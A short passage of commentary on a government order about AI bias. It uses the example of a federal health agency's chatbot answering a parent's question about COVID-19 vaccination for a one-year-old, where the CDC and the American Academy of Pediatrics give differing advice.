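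The government also has a stake in what counts as bias, since its own vaccine policy is in dispute. If a parent asked a federal health agency's chatbot whether a healthy one-year-old should get a COVID-19 vaccine, an accurate answer would explain that the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics give different advice, and why. An official who wanted the chatbot to repeat only the government's advice could call that answer biased, but the order's text would support giving it.
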